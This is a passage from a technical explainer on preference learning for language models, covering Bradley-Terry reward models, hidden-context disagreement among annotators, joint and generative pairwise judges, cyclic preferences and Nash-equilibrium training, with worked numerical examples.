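Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C, which sum to 2.1, but the pooled value is 4.0. They differ because pooling averages the two groups' probabilities, and σ, which converts log-odds to probabilities, isn't linear. Averaging the groups' log-odds would have given 2, 2 and 4, which do add up.

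The last column shows the best fit when all three pairs are equally common. It puts A, B and C in the right order, and its probabilities are off by about 5 percentage points. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that such a fit is, in general, the Bradley-Terry model closest to the pooled probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The scores therefore depend on the choice of pairs as well as on people's preferences. If nobody had compared A with C, the fitted gaps from A to B and from B to C would both be 1.05, and the model would predict that 89% of people prefer A to C.

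Pukdee and colleagues also show that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if, for each prompt, the winner is drawn from one source and the loser is drawn independently from another. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times as likely the winning source is to produce it as the losing source. A developer might set this up by always labeling a strong model's response as better than a weak model's. The scores could still be poor guides to quality. If the strong model opens 30% of its answers with a certain phrase and the weak one 10%, the phrase alone adds ln 3, or about 1.1 points, whether or not readers like it.

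### A vote that nobody announced

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating another. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that the same rule underlies policies trained with DPO.

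If hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every response, the Borda count gives the same order as people's average utility (how much a response is worth to them). Otherwise the two orders may differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else (invented figures). Its average value is 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of comparisons go against it, so the reward model scores a response that includes it 1.39 lower than one that leaves it out.

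Regression on honest ratings would get this case right, since it learns the average. But it would also give the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

The fit can even score Y above X when most annotators prefer X and X is worth more on average. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the other 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X. Let X, Y and Z be worth 10, 1 and 0 to the larger group, and 0, 2 and 1 to the smaller one. X has the highest average value and wins a majority against each rival. But averaged over both rivals, X's chance of winning is 60%, while Y's is 70% because Y always beats Z. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts Y ahead of X by 0.31 and predicts that 58% of people will choose Y over X, when only 40% do. The preferences here don't run in a circle, so this failure is separate from the one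 caused by circular preferences.

The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the larger group falsely claims to prefer Z to Y, Y's average falls to 40%, and X ranks first. Annotators who know how the system works could do this.

### Noise or disagreement?

You generally can't identify hidden groups in the data from single comparisons by anonymous annotators. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show why in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Suppose half of all annotators choose A and half choose B. Everyone may be unsure and answer differently from day to day, there may be two groups with firm, opposite views, or nobody may have a preference but the form makes them pick. All three cases produce the same data, but the first calls for averaging out the noise, the second for personalizing the policy, and the third for asking a better question.

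In the beach example, the mismatch between 2.1 and 4.0 proves that the pooled data don't follow Bradley-Terry. But the mismatch would be the same if each person chose A over B 74% of the time, B over C 74% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time.

You can tell the three explanations apart by asking the same person twice and by letting people answer "no preference". Two different annotators comparing A and B disagree 38% of the time, but one annotator comparing them twice gives different answers only 27% of the time, because people in the nerves group nearly always stick with A. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two rates measures stable disagreement. The "no preference" answers measure the forced choices.

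They tested this only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels per question and up to 64 repeats. Most real pairs have one label, so a developer would have to pool many similar questions. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their views look more stable than they are.

Repeated labels measure how much stable disagreement there is, but to learn what each group wants, you need several different choices from the same person. In the beach example, 49% of people would choose both A over B and B over C if there are two groups, compared with 55% if there is only one and its choices are independent. Rankings are useful because they record these combinations of choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that identifying annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses. Stronger assumptions might relax that requirement.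 Fang and colleagues point to research on mixtures in which every group follows Bradley-Terry, though they call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that estimate hidden types and train a policy for each.

### Is a rough average good enough?

Someone who uses the standard loss could reply that a single policy has to serve everyone, so some kind of average is unavoidable, and a rough one may be good enough. This reply has some merit. The fit ranked the beach summaries correctly. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models also did nearly as well on new labelers as on the ones they were trained on, which suggests that preferences overlap a lot, at least among people hired for the same job.

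Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a direct test on Bai and colleagues' data, in which annotators judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on all of them, with no indication of which criterion applied. They then gave all three models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

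| Training data | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, score distribution, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model's accuracy on helpfulness is only 4.4 points below the specialist's, but it scores the jailbroken response higher in a quarter of cases, nearly seven times as often as the harmlessness model does. A rough average works well when the groups mostly agree and badly on the prompts where they conflict. Overall accuracy can still be high because such prompts may be rare in the test set.

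The last row uses Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning. The reward model outputs a probability for each of several score levels, much like the grade distributions used with ratings, so a response that one group loves and another hates gets a wide spread. The developer then judges each response by a score near the bottom of its distribution (the 1st percentile). This roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard combined model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points.

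The spread can also show that hidden context exists. In another version of the method, which outputs a mean and a variance, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

A developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed can more simply train separate reward models and decide openly how to weigh them. That isn't possible when annotators interpret the same instruction differently and nobody records how.

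## What changes when the model reads both responses together?

A joint comparison model can reproduce the pooled log-odds for the three beach summaries, which separate scores could not: 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C, and 4.0 for A over C. It reads the prompt and two responses in one input and outputs one number for the pair, so its output for A over C doesn't have to equal the sum of its outputs for A over B and B over C.

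Nie and colleagues train the joint model in CharacterFlywheel with ordinary cross-entropy. Let s(x, y_1, y_2) be the output, and let t be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 if the annotator preferred the second. The loss is

L = −t log σ(s) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(s))

The joint model's output s is a predicted log-odds, like a score difference. Replacing s with r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) gives the Bradley-Terry loss, so a model that scores each response separately is a restricted version of a joint model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the restriction as an assumption that preferences depend on the quality of each item and not on interactions between them.

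Some developers use the language model's existing output layer instead of adding a new one. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) label the two responses A and B and fine-tune a language model to produce the letter of the better one as its next token. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two letters, the predicted chance that A is better is p_A / (p_A + p_B). For example, if p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.3, that chance is about 67%.

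Joint reading should help most when the responses differ in a small detail. Suppose two beach summaries are identical except that one gives the date as "tomorrow" and the other wrongly gives it as "next month". A model that scores each summary separately has to detect the error without seeing the correct version, and lower the score by enough to matter. A joint model can find the words that differ and check only those against the post.

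In exchange, the developer can no longer score a response on its own. Meta's rejection sampling, for example, keeps the best of several drafts only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. A joint model can pick the best draft, but the developer would need something to compare that draft with to check whether it is good enough.

### Which response comes first

A joint model has to read the responses in some order, and the order can change its output. In a left-to-right language model, the network can use the first response while it processes the second, but it can't use the second while it processes the first. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) traces the problem to position embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position in the input.

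Unbalanced training data makes position bias worse. If the better response comes first in 60% of the pairs, the network can reduce its loss by adding ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, to every output, regardless of the texts. Jiang, Dong, Nie and their colleagues all randomize the order in training so that position doesn't predict which response is better.

Randomizing takes away the incentive, but the trained model can still give different answers in the two orders. Consistent answers require s(x, A, B) = −s(x, B, A). A developer can enforce this by running the model in both orders and averaging the log-odds in favor of A:

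d(A, B) = ½ [s(x, A, B) − s(x, B, A)]

Suppose the output is 1.6 when A comes first and −0.4 when B comes first. The second output means log-odds of 0.4 in favor of A, so the average is 1.0 and A has a 73% chance of being preferred. Coming first adds 0.6 to the output in both runs, and averaging cancels it. On a closer pair, the outputs might be 0.8 and 0.4. Each run then favors whichever response comes first, but the average log-odds favor A by only 0.2, a 55% chance of being preferred.

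Averaging the probabilities would also make the answers consistent, but a constant bonus for the first position would no longer cancel exactly. Either method doubles the compute and doesn't correct errors that occur in both orders.

### PairRM, an early small model

Jiang and colleagues wanted to choose among the answers that 11 open language models gave to the same prompt. They argued that such answers are often too close in quality to score separately, especially when they are short and differ by only a few words. Their method, PairRanker, puts the prompt and two answers into one input, with a special marker before each of the three parts. A small head takes the network's hidden states at the markers and outputs one number for each answer. The difference between the numbers is the model's confidence that the first answer is better. Each number is valid only for that pair, and an answer's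 number can change when it is paired with a different answer.

The paper's loss has only a term that raises the winner's score. A network could minimize the loss as written by giving every answer a very high score, so the actual training presumably also lowers the loser's score.

The labels in the original experiments came from automatic measures of how closely each answer resembled a reference answer. Eleven answers give 55 pairs per prompt, but Jiang and colleagues found that training on five of those pairs was enough for decent results. PairRM applies the same method to human preferences. It was released in November 2023 with 0.4 billion parameters, according to the notes for the software package *llm-blender 0.0.2* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2024). According to a copy of the model card at AlphaNeural, PairRM is based on Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-large and was trained on six human-preference datasets.

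Dong and colleagues cite a project that used PairRM, a small model, to train a much larger policy. That policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark. This shows that PairRM's comparisons are useful for training, but not that they are more useful than separate scores from a model of the same size.

### Is joint reading more accurate?

The best evidence comes from experiments that train both designs on the same data. Dong and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Nie and colleagues did it with models built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, three annotators judged each pair of chat responses. The figures below are accuracies on pairs where all three agreed.

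| Test | Separate scorer | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat (Dong and colleagues) | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 86.4% | 94.7% |
| Meta chats, trained on unanimous labels (Nie and colleagues) | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| Meta chats, trained on all labels | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Meta chats, trained on one random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

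Dong and colleagues' joint model has a clear advantage only in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. That fits the idea that reading both responses together helps a model find the one step where two solutions diverge. But some of the 8.3-point gap may arise because the joint model answers through the word-prediction layer that Llama 3 already had, while the separate scorer has a new head that starts from random weights.

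Nie and colleagues found smaller but consistent gaps of 1.5 to 2.0 points. The joint model also did better, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, when they tested against the label of one randomly chosen annotator. Before this training, both designs were about 67% accurate on the unanimous pairs, so the joint model gained 5.0 to 5.8 points from the data and the separate scorer gained about 4. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a similar difference for images of vehicles in driving scenes, with 95% for the joint model and 91% for the separate scorer. Both designs used the same frozen image network.

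In at least one experiment, however, joint reading did worse: the HelpSteer2 joint models, trained on a small dataset, scored below every scalar model on RewardBench. With enough data, joint reading probably gives a modest gain in accuracy, and perhaps a large one on reasoning.

Meta trains its policy on the separate scorer, even though that scorer is less accurate. In evaluation, it uses both models to estimate how often a new version of the chat model beats the old one. Once a policy has trained on the separate scorer's output, a higher score from that scorer is weak evidence of improvement, so a second model is a useful check, though not an independent one, because both models start from the same language model and learn from the same preferences.

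The twelfth version of the chat model had an estimated win rate of 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic, and in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. Their win-rate chart separates the reward models by their training traffic, not by how they are designed, so it doesn't show whether the joint model would have revealed the problem sooner.

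### Judges that write first

Many recent joint models are generative judges, which write a comparison before they give a verdict. Developers can train such a judge with reinforcement learning by rewarding it when its verdict matches the human label. RM-R1, one of these judges, first classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. On reasoning prompts, it solves the problem itself before judging the two responses.

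When a generative judge beats a Bradley-Terry model, the reason could be the joint reading or the writing. Song and colleagues provide a way to tell these apart, because their method, IRPM, trains a judge that writes a critique but reads only one response. They trained all three designs from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the same 21,000 human comparisons:

| Design | Reads | Writes first | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
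|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One response | No | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pairwise judge | Both responses | Yes | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
| IRPM | One response | Yes | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

On average, the judge that reads one response recovers 5.5 of the pairwise judge's 6.1-point advantage, so most of the advantage seems to come from the writing and the training that goes with it. But on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors, reading both responses together adds another 4.7 points. On JudgeBench, the judge that reads one response scores 3.5 points higher, but that test has only 350 pairs, so the gap could easily be chance.

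IRPM learns to score responses from labeled pairs, without human grades. For each pair, the model writes several critiques of the chosen response and several of the rejected one, each ending in a score. In the version that worked best, a critique of the chosen response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a critique of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the chosen response's average. Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 9 and 6, averaging 7.5, and the rejected one gets 5, 7, 6 and 8, averaging 6.5. The critiques that gave the chosen response a 6 and the rejected response an 8 are penalized, and reinforcement learning makes the other six more likely.

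This procedure trains the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps, so a difference of 1 doesn't correspond to any fixed log-odds. Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley-Terry probability as the reward, but training collapsed because the model could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart. Written scores also tie more often than the output of a scalar head. IRPM's scores tied on 8.2% of test pairs, and averaging the scores from eight critiques reduced this to 0.47%.

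*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same reward, but its judge also writes grading criteria for each prompt. At 8 billion parameters, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data did better on RewardBench (86.3% to 84.3%), but PaTaRM did much better on RM-Bench (78.7% to 70.3%). The untrained language model scored 71.0% on RM-Bench when it judged in writing, so the Bradley-Terry model apparently gained nothing there from its training.

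PaTaRM was better than the Bradley-Terry model at picking the best of eight drafts when a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote them. PaTaRM's picks won 20.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, and the Bradley-Terry model's picks won 14.7%. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts, both models' picks won 59.9%.

### The cost of eight responses

A model that scores responses separately runs once per response, so eight responses take eight runs. A joint model that compares every pair needs 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 runs, or 56 to cover both orders. Each joint run is also longer because it contains two responses. With a 300-token prompt and 100-token responses, separate scoring processes 3,200 tokens, while joint comparison processes 14,000, or 28,000 for both orders.

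If you only need the best response, you can save runs by comparing the first two, keeping the winner, comparing it with the third, and so on. Jiang and colleagues do this and run each comparison in both orders, which takes 14 runs for eight responses. This method doesn't produce a full ranking, and one wrong comparison can eliminate the best response. Song and colleagues describe two other shortcuts, a knockout tournament and a comparison of every response with one sampled reference, but note that nobody has clearly measured how much these approximations reduce performance.

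*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that reads a whole group of responses at once instead of comparing pairs. The judge also reads the prompt and a written principle, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. It then writes its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking in one output. Training penalizes it more for swapping two responses of very different quality than for swapping two similar ones. A single reading takes little compute, but order effects are harder to remove because even eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, too many to average over.

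Writing critiques adds computing time to every run. In Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the pairwise judge RM-R1 took 560 seconds per training step to judge the responses, while IRPM, which reads one response at a time, took 210. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours later. The plain Bradley-Terry model was the fastest. Developers can also use the saved time to generate more critiques. When they averaged four critiques per response, which took about as much computation as a pairwise judge, the policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 56.6%, a larger gain than with RM-R1. However, the two judges were trained on different data, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reading one response at a time.

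### Turning comparisons into rewards

Some training methods can use comparisons directly. DPO, for example, needs only a winner and a loser, so a joint model can label pairs of the policy's responses without scoring either one. Most reinforcement learning methods, however, need a number for each response.

The simplest solution is to compare every response to a prompt with the same reference response and use the log-odds of beating it as the reward. If Bradley-Terry holds, this is r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref), the ordinary score with its free constant fixed by the reference. A developer can also use the probability of winning, but it makes differences between very good responses look smaller. For example, log-odds of 3 and 5 become probabilities of 95% and 99%.

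If Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, the gap between two responses' rewards depends on which response is the reference. With B as the reference, the three beach summaries get 1.05 for A, 0 for B and −1.05 for C, so A is 1.05 ahead of B. With C as the reference, A gets 4.0 and B gets 1.05, so A is 2.95 ahead of B.

Using the whole group removes the dependence on a single reference. Jiang and colleagues add up each response's log-odds against all the others, in both orders, and this worked better in their experiments than counting wins. Averaged over the n responses in the group, the score is

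r_i = (1/n) Σ_j d(i, j)

where d(i, j) is the order-averaged log-odds from before, and a response's log-odds against itself is 0. A gets (1.05 + 4.0) / 3 = 1.68, B gets 0, and C gets −1.68. Of all possible scores, these have differences closest to the joint model's log-odds in squared error. The gaps of 1.68 are larger than the 1.32 in the Bradley-Terry fit, because that fit works with probabilities, and the difference between log-odds of 3 and 4 hardly matters there.

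In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train agents to fix software bugs, and automatic tests score each attempt 1 or 0. The policy learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails. Wu and colleagues therefore have the policy itself compare the failed attempts. It reads summaries of two attempts and a correct solution, picks the attempt that made more progress, and marks its preference as slight, clear or strong. The researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model to a limited schedule of these comparisons.

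For eight failed attempts, they replace the 28 possible comparisons with a Swiss-style tournament, a format familiar from chess. Each round pairs attempts that have won about equally often and avoids rematches where it can. Five rounds of four matches make 20 comparisons. Each match uses one random order, so a preference for the first position adds noise instead of consistently helping the same attempt. The scores s then minimize

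L = −Σ α log σ(s_winner − s_loser) + (λ/2) Σ s²

where α is 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of the preference, as in Nvidia's scaled loss. The second term keeps the scores of unbeaten attempts finite. Fitting a separate score for each item makes sense here, since each attempt plays five matches and nobody needs to score it again.

To turn the fitted scores into rewards, Wu and colleagues standardize them within each task, set those near the average to zero, and rescale the rest to between −0.15 and 0.15, so a failed attempt always earns less than a successful one. The rescaling discards the log-odds, so eight nearly equal attempts can end up with rewards as far apart as those of eight attempts with a clear best and worst.

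On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, the extra rewards raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 31.0% to 33.2%. With longer training, they raised it from 32.1% to 34.7%. A 32-billion-parameter model improved by 1.1 points. Random rewards of the same size left the smaller model at 30.9%, so the ranking seems to matter. But the reported standard deviations, 0.5 to 1.7 points, come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. The judge also sees a correct solution, which training on test results alone doesn't use, so part of the improvement may come from that information.

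## Can a single score represent preferences that run in a circle?

Suppose people's preferences among three responses run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can match this, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A also scores higher than C.

When all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted 70% for each pair would have an average loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611.

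To prove that no other scores do better, write d_AB for r_A − r_B, and so on around the circle. The expected loss on a pair is f(d) = −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), a curve that bends upward everywhere, so the average of f is never below f of the average. The proof then takes two lines:

d_AB + d_BC + d_CA = 0

⅓ [f(d_AB) + f(d_BC) + f(d_CA)] ≥ f(0) = ln 2

Scores that fit two of the pairs exactly give a higher average loss than equal scores. Scores of 0.85, 0 and −0.85 predict 70% for A over B and for B over C, but only 16% for C over A, which raises the average loss to 0.859. Equal scores are still the best fit when the cycle is stronger. If each preference were 99%, they would remain the best fit, even though a model that could fit each pair separately would reach a loss of 0.056.

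Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. In the balanced cycle, all three averages are 50%. In unbalanced data, how often each pair is compared determines the ranking. If A and B are compared in 80% of the data and the other two pairs in 10% each, the fit scores A 0.34 above C and C 0.34 above B, so it predicts the wrong winner for two of the three pairs.

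### Three vectors on a circle

A joint comparison model can learn the cycle, but it has to read every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each response alone and outputs a vector, a short list of numbers, in place of a score. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the predicted log-odds that people prefer i to j are

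s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the product (it is antisymmetric), so the probabilities of i beating j and of j beating i always add up to 1. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

When both vectors have length 1, the product is the sine of the angle from i to j, measured counterclockwise. Put the three responses 120 degrees apart:

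| Response | Angle | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| B | 120° | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| C | 240° | −0.5 | −0.866 |

For A over B, the product is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. B over C and C over A give the same number because each step is another 120 degrees around the circle. Log-odds of 0.866 correspond to a probability of 70.4%, and shortening each vector by about 1% gives exactly 70%.

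In practice, Zhang and colleagues' models output between two and eight numbers per response. Each pair of numbers forms a subspace with its own product. The model multiplies each product by a weight computed from the prompt, then adds the results. The weights matter because each response's vector of numbers always has length 1. With one subspace and a weight of 1, the log-odds could never exceed 1, so the model could never predict more than a 73% chance that one response is preferred over another. Zhang and colleagues also prove that vectors of 2n numbers can reproduce any antisymmetric table of log-odds between n responses.

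Scoring still takes little compute because the most demanding step, running the language model, happens only once per response. For 16 responses, each of the 120 comparisons then takes only a few multiplications. A developer who needs only each response's average log-odds against the group can skip the comparisons and multiply the response's vector by the group's average vector, which gives the same result.

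Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM on four sets of cyclic preferences that they built from UltraFeedback, apparently by judging each comparison on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in each set, and a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking of three responses can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so no model that uses single scores could exceed 67%. The Bradley-Terry model came close to that limit on three of the sets, although Zhang and colleagues describe its result as being like random guessing. Because the cycles were artificial, the test shows that vectors can represent cyclic preferences, but not whether vectors are needed to represent people's preferences.

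On RewardBench, the GPM scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Each GPM score is the best from four vector sizes. But each RewardBench test has only two responses, which can't form a cycle, so something in the GPM's design other than its ability to represent cycles must explain the gain, perhaps the extra outputs or the limit on vector length.

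### A score for the ranking and a vector for the rest

Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than A, B and C. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a GPM with two numbers per response can't represent this. In such a model, a response beats exactly those whose vectors lie within the next 180 degrees counterclockwise. Because A, B and C form a cycle, their vectors surround the center of the circle, so no half-circle contains all three and D can't beat them all. Using more numbers per response solves this in many cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member.

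Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds an ordinary score to the vector:

s(i, j) = (r_i − r_j) + vector product of i and j

If D scores 3, the others score 0, and the vector product stays between −1 and 1, then D's log-odds against each rival are at least 2, so D is preferred with a probability of at least 88%. The vectors can still make the preferences among A, B and C run in a cycle.

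The vector part can improve predictions even when nobody's preferences run in a circle, so an improvement doesn't prove that people's preferences are cyclic. For the three beach summaries, pooling two groups of annotators gave log-odds of 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C, and 4.0 for A over C. The best-fitting scores were 1.68, 0 and −1.68. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves −0.63 for A over B, −0.63 for B over C, and +0.63 for A over C. This remainder is a perfect cycle, although the preferences themselves rank A above B above C.

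Huang and colleagues trained all three designs on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. For the two vector designs, the table gives the better of two vector sizes:

| Design | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| HRC | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The GPM's large lead on the original RewardBench has almost disappeared on this test, and HRC's lead is small too. Huang and colleagues removed the limit on vector length from the larger Llama version of HRC, which was supposed to lower its score. The score instead rose from 70.7% to 71.3%, above every complete model in the table. Differences of under a point probably mean little here.

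### Training when no response is best

A policy that always gives response A would lose 70% of comparisons to one that always gives C. Policies that always give B or always give C would lose just as often to one of the other responses. A policy that gives each response a third of the time avoids this weakness. Against A, it wins 50% of the time when it also answers A, 30% when it answers B, and 70% when it answers C, for an average of 50%. It also averages 50% against B or C.

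Munos and colleagues make this the goal of training. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result against any opponent:

π* = arg max_π min_π' P(π preferred to π')

The two policies are players in a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and π* is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can do better by switching alone. No other policy therefore beats π* on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if it may choose responses at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls it a von Neumann winner.

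In each training step, the current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. A joint comparison model estimates the probability that people prefer the policy's response. The policy's reward is that probability minus one half, with the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

If a policy trains against itself and mostly answers A, it learns to answer C, then B, then A again, and it may keep circling. Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, instead trains the policy against a blend of its current and initial versions. They prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, in an idealized setting where training can adjust each response's probability separately.

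Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. A policy trained against a blend of itself and the initial policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the initial policy, beat a standard RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained only against itself won 48.9%, and one trained only against the initial policy won 14.8%. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because the two use different preference models that may differ in quality.

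They also argue that an equilibrium treats divided populations better. For example, three groups of people might compare three responses. Each group firmly prefers one response to another and has no opinion on the other two pairs, and the pooled preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the population, one response gets a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score than the others, and a policy that simply maximizes the score always gives that response. The equilibrium gives the three responses 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time.

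This example exaggerates the practical difference because it ignores the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The three scores are close together, each only about 0.03 from the next. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and an initial policy that gives each response equally often, ordinary RLHF would produce the three responses roughly 44%, 32% and 24% of the time.

### Do the vectors help train a policy?

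Zhang and colleagues trained chat policies with the GPM and with Bradley-Terry models, using two algorithms, two reward-model sizes and three rounds of training. On AlpacaEval 2, the GPM's policies had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons. But they also wrote longer responses in all 12, and after correction for length their win rate was lower in 10. In the most extreme case, the GPM's policy averaged 3,249 tokens per response and the Bradley-Terry policy averaged 1,969.

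Huang and colleagues use HRC in a self-play method that changes the balance between the score part and the vector part over time. In round t, it uses

s_t = (1 + 1/√t) × score part + (1 − 1/√t) × vector part

In the first round, this doubles the score part and ignores the vector part. By the third round, it multiplies the score part by 1.58 and the vector part by 0.42. With preference models built on Gemma 2B, this method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena Hard, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry and 42.1% for the GPM, both with ordinary self-play. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 44.75%, which was 1.75 points higher than HRC with a fixed balance. The method did best on these tests while relying mainly on the single score, so the results give little reason to think that cycles were the main obstacle.

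In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain. Their policy generates eight responses to a prompt, and a GPM with three subspaces compares them. Within each subspace, they average each response's products against the other seven, then rescale these averages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then apply the prompt's weights and add the three results to get the response's reward.

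The rescaling keeps one quality from dominating the reward. Suppose one subspace mostly tracks length and its averages run from −0.9 to 0.9, while another tracks accuracy and runs from −0.1 to 0.1. A plain sum would mostly reward length. After rescaling, both have the same spread. But rescaling also amplifies a subspace that contains only noise.

As a second safeguard, the program tracks how much each subspace contributes to the variation between responses. If these shares drift too far from their starting values, it gives less weight to the subspaces whose shares have grown and increases the penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

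Starting from Llama 3 8B, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.9% for the same kind of reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens compared with 1,893. Without the drift safeguard, its win rate was 3.7 points lower.

Most of the 14.6-point gain probably has little to do with cycles. A GPM with one subspace can already represent the 70% cycle, but the method scored 44.2% with one subspace, and going from one to three added 12.3 of the 14.6 points. Umer and colleagues also trained only one base policy, took all their preference data from one collection, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Other developers would need to repeat the result before treating it as a general advantage of vectors.

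### How often do real preferences run in a circle?

None of these experiments measures how often people's preferences are cyclic. Zhang, Huang and their colleagues constructed the cycles in their tests. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences contain cycles, but give no rate. Munos and colleagues more cautiously describe the question as a subject of long-standing research, citing the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*.

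Cycles within one person's preferences are plausible. Raheja and Pochhi explain that they can arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose summary A is slightly longer and more detailed than B, and B is slightly longer and more detailed than C. A reader who ignores small differences in length chooses A over B and B over C for the extra detail. But A is much longer than C, so the reader notices the length and picks C over A.

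Ordinary preference data can't show how common circular preferences are, because most prompts have only one labeled pair. When labelers rank several responses, as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did, the ranking format rules out cycles.

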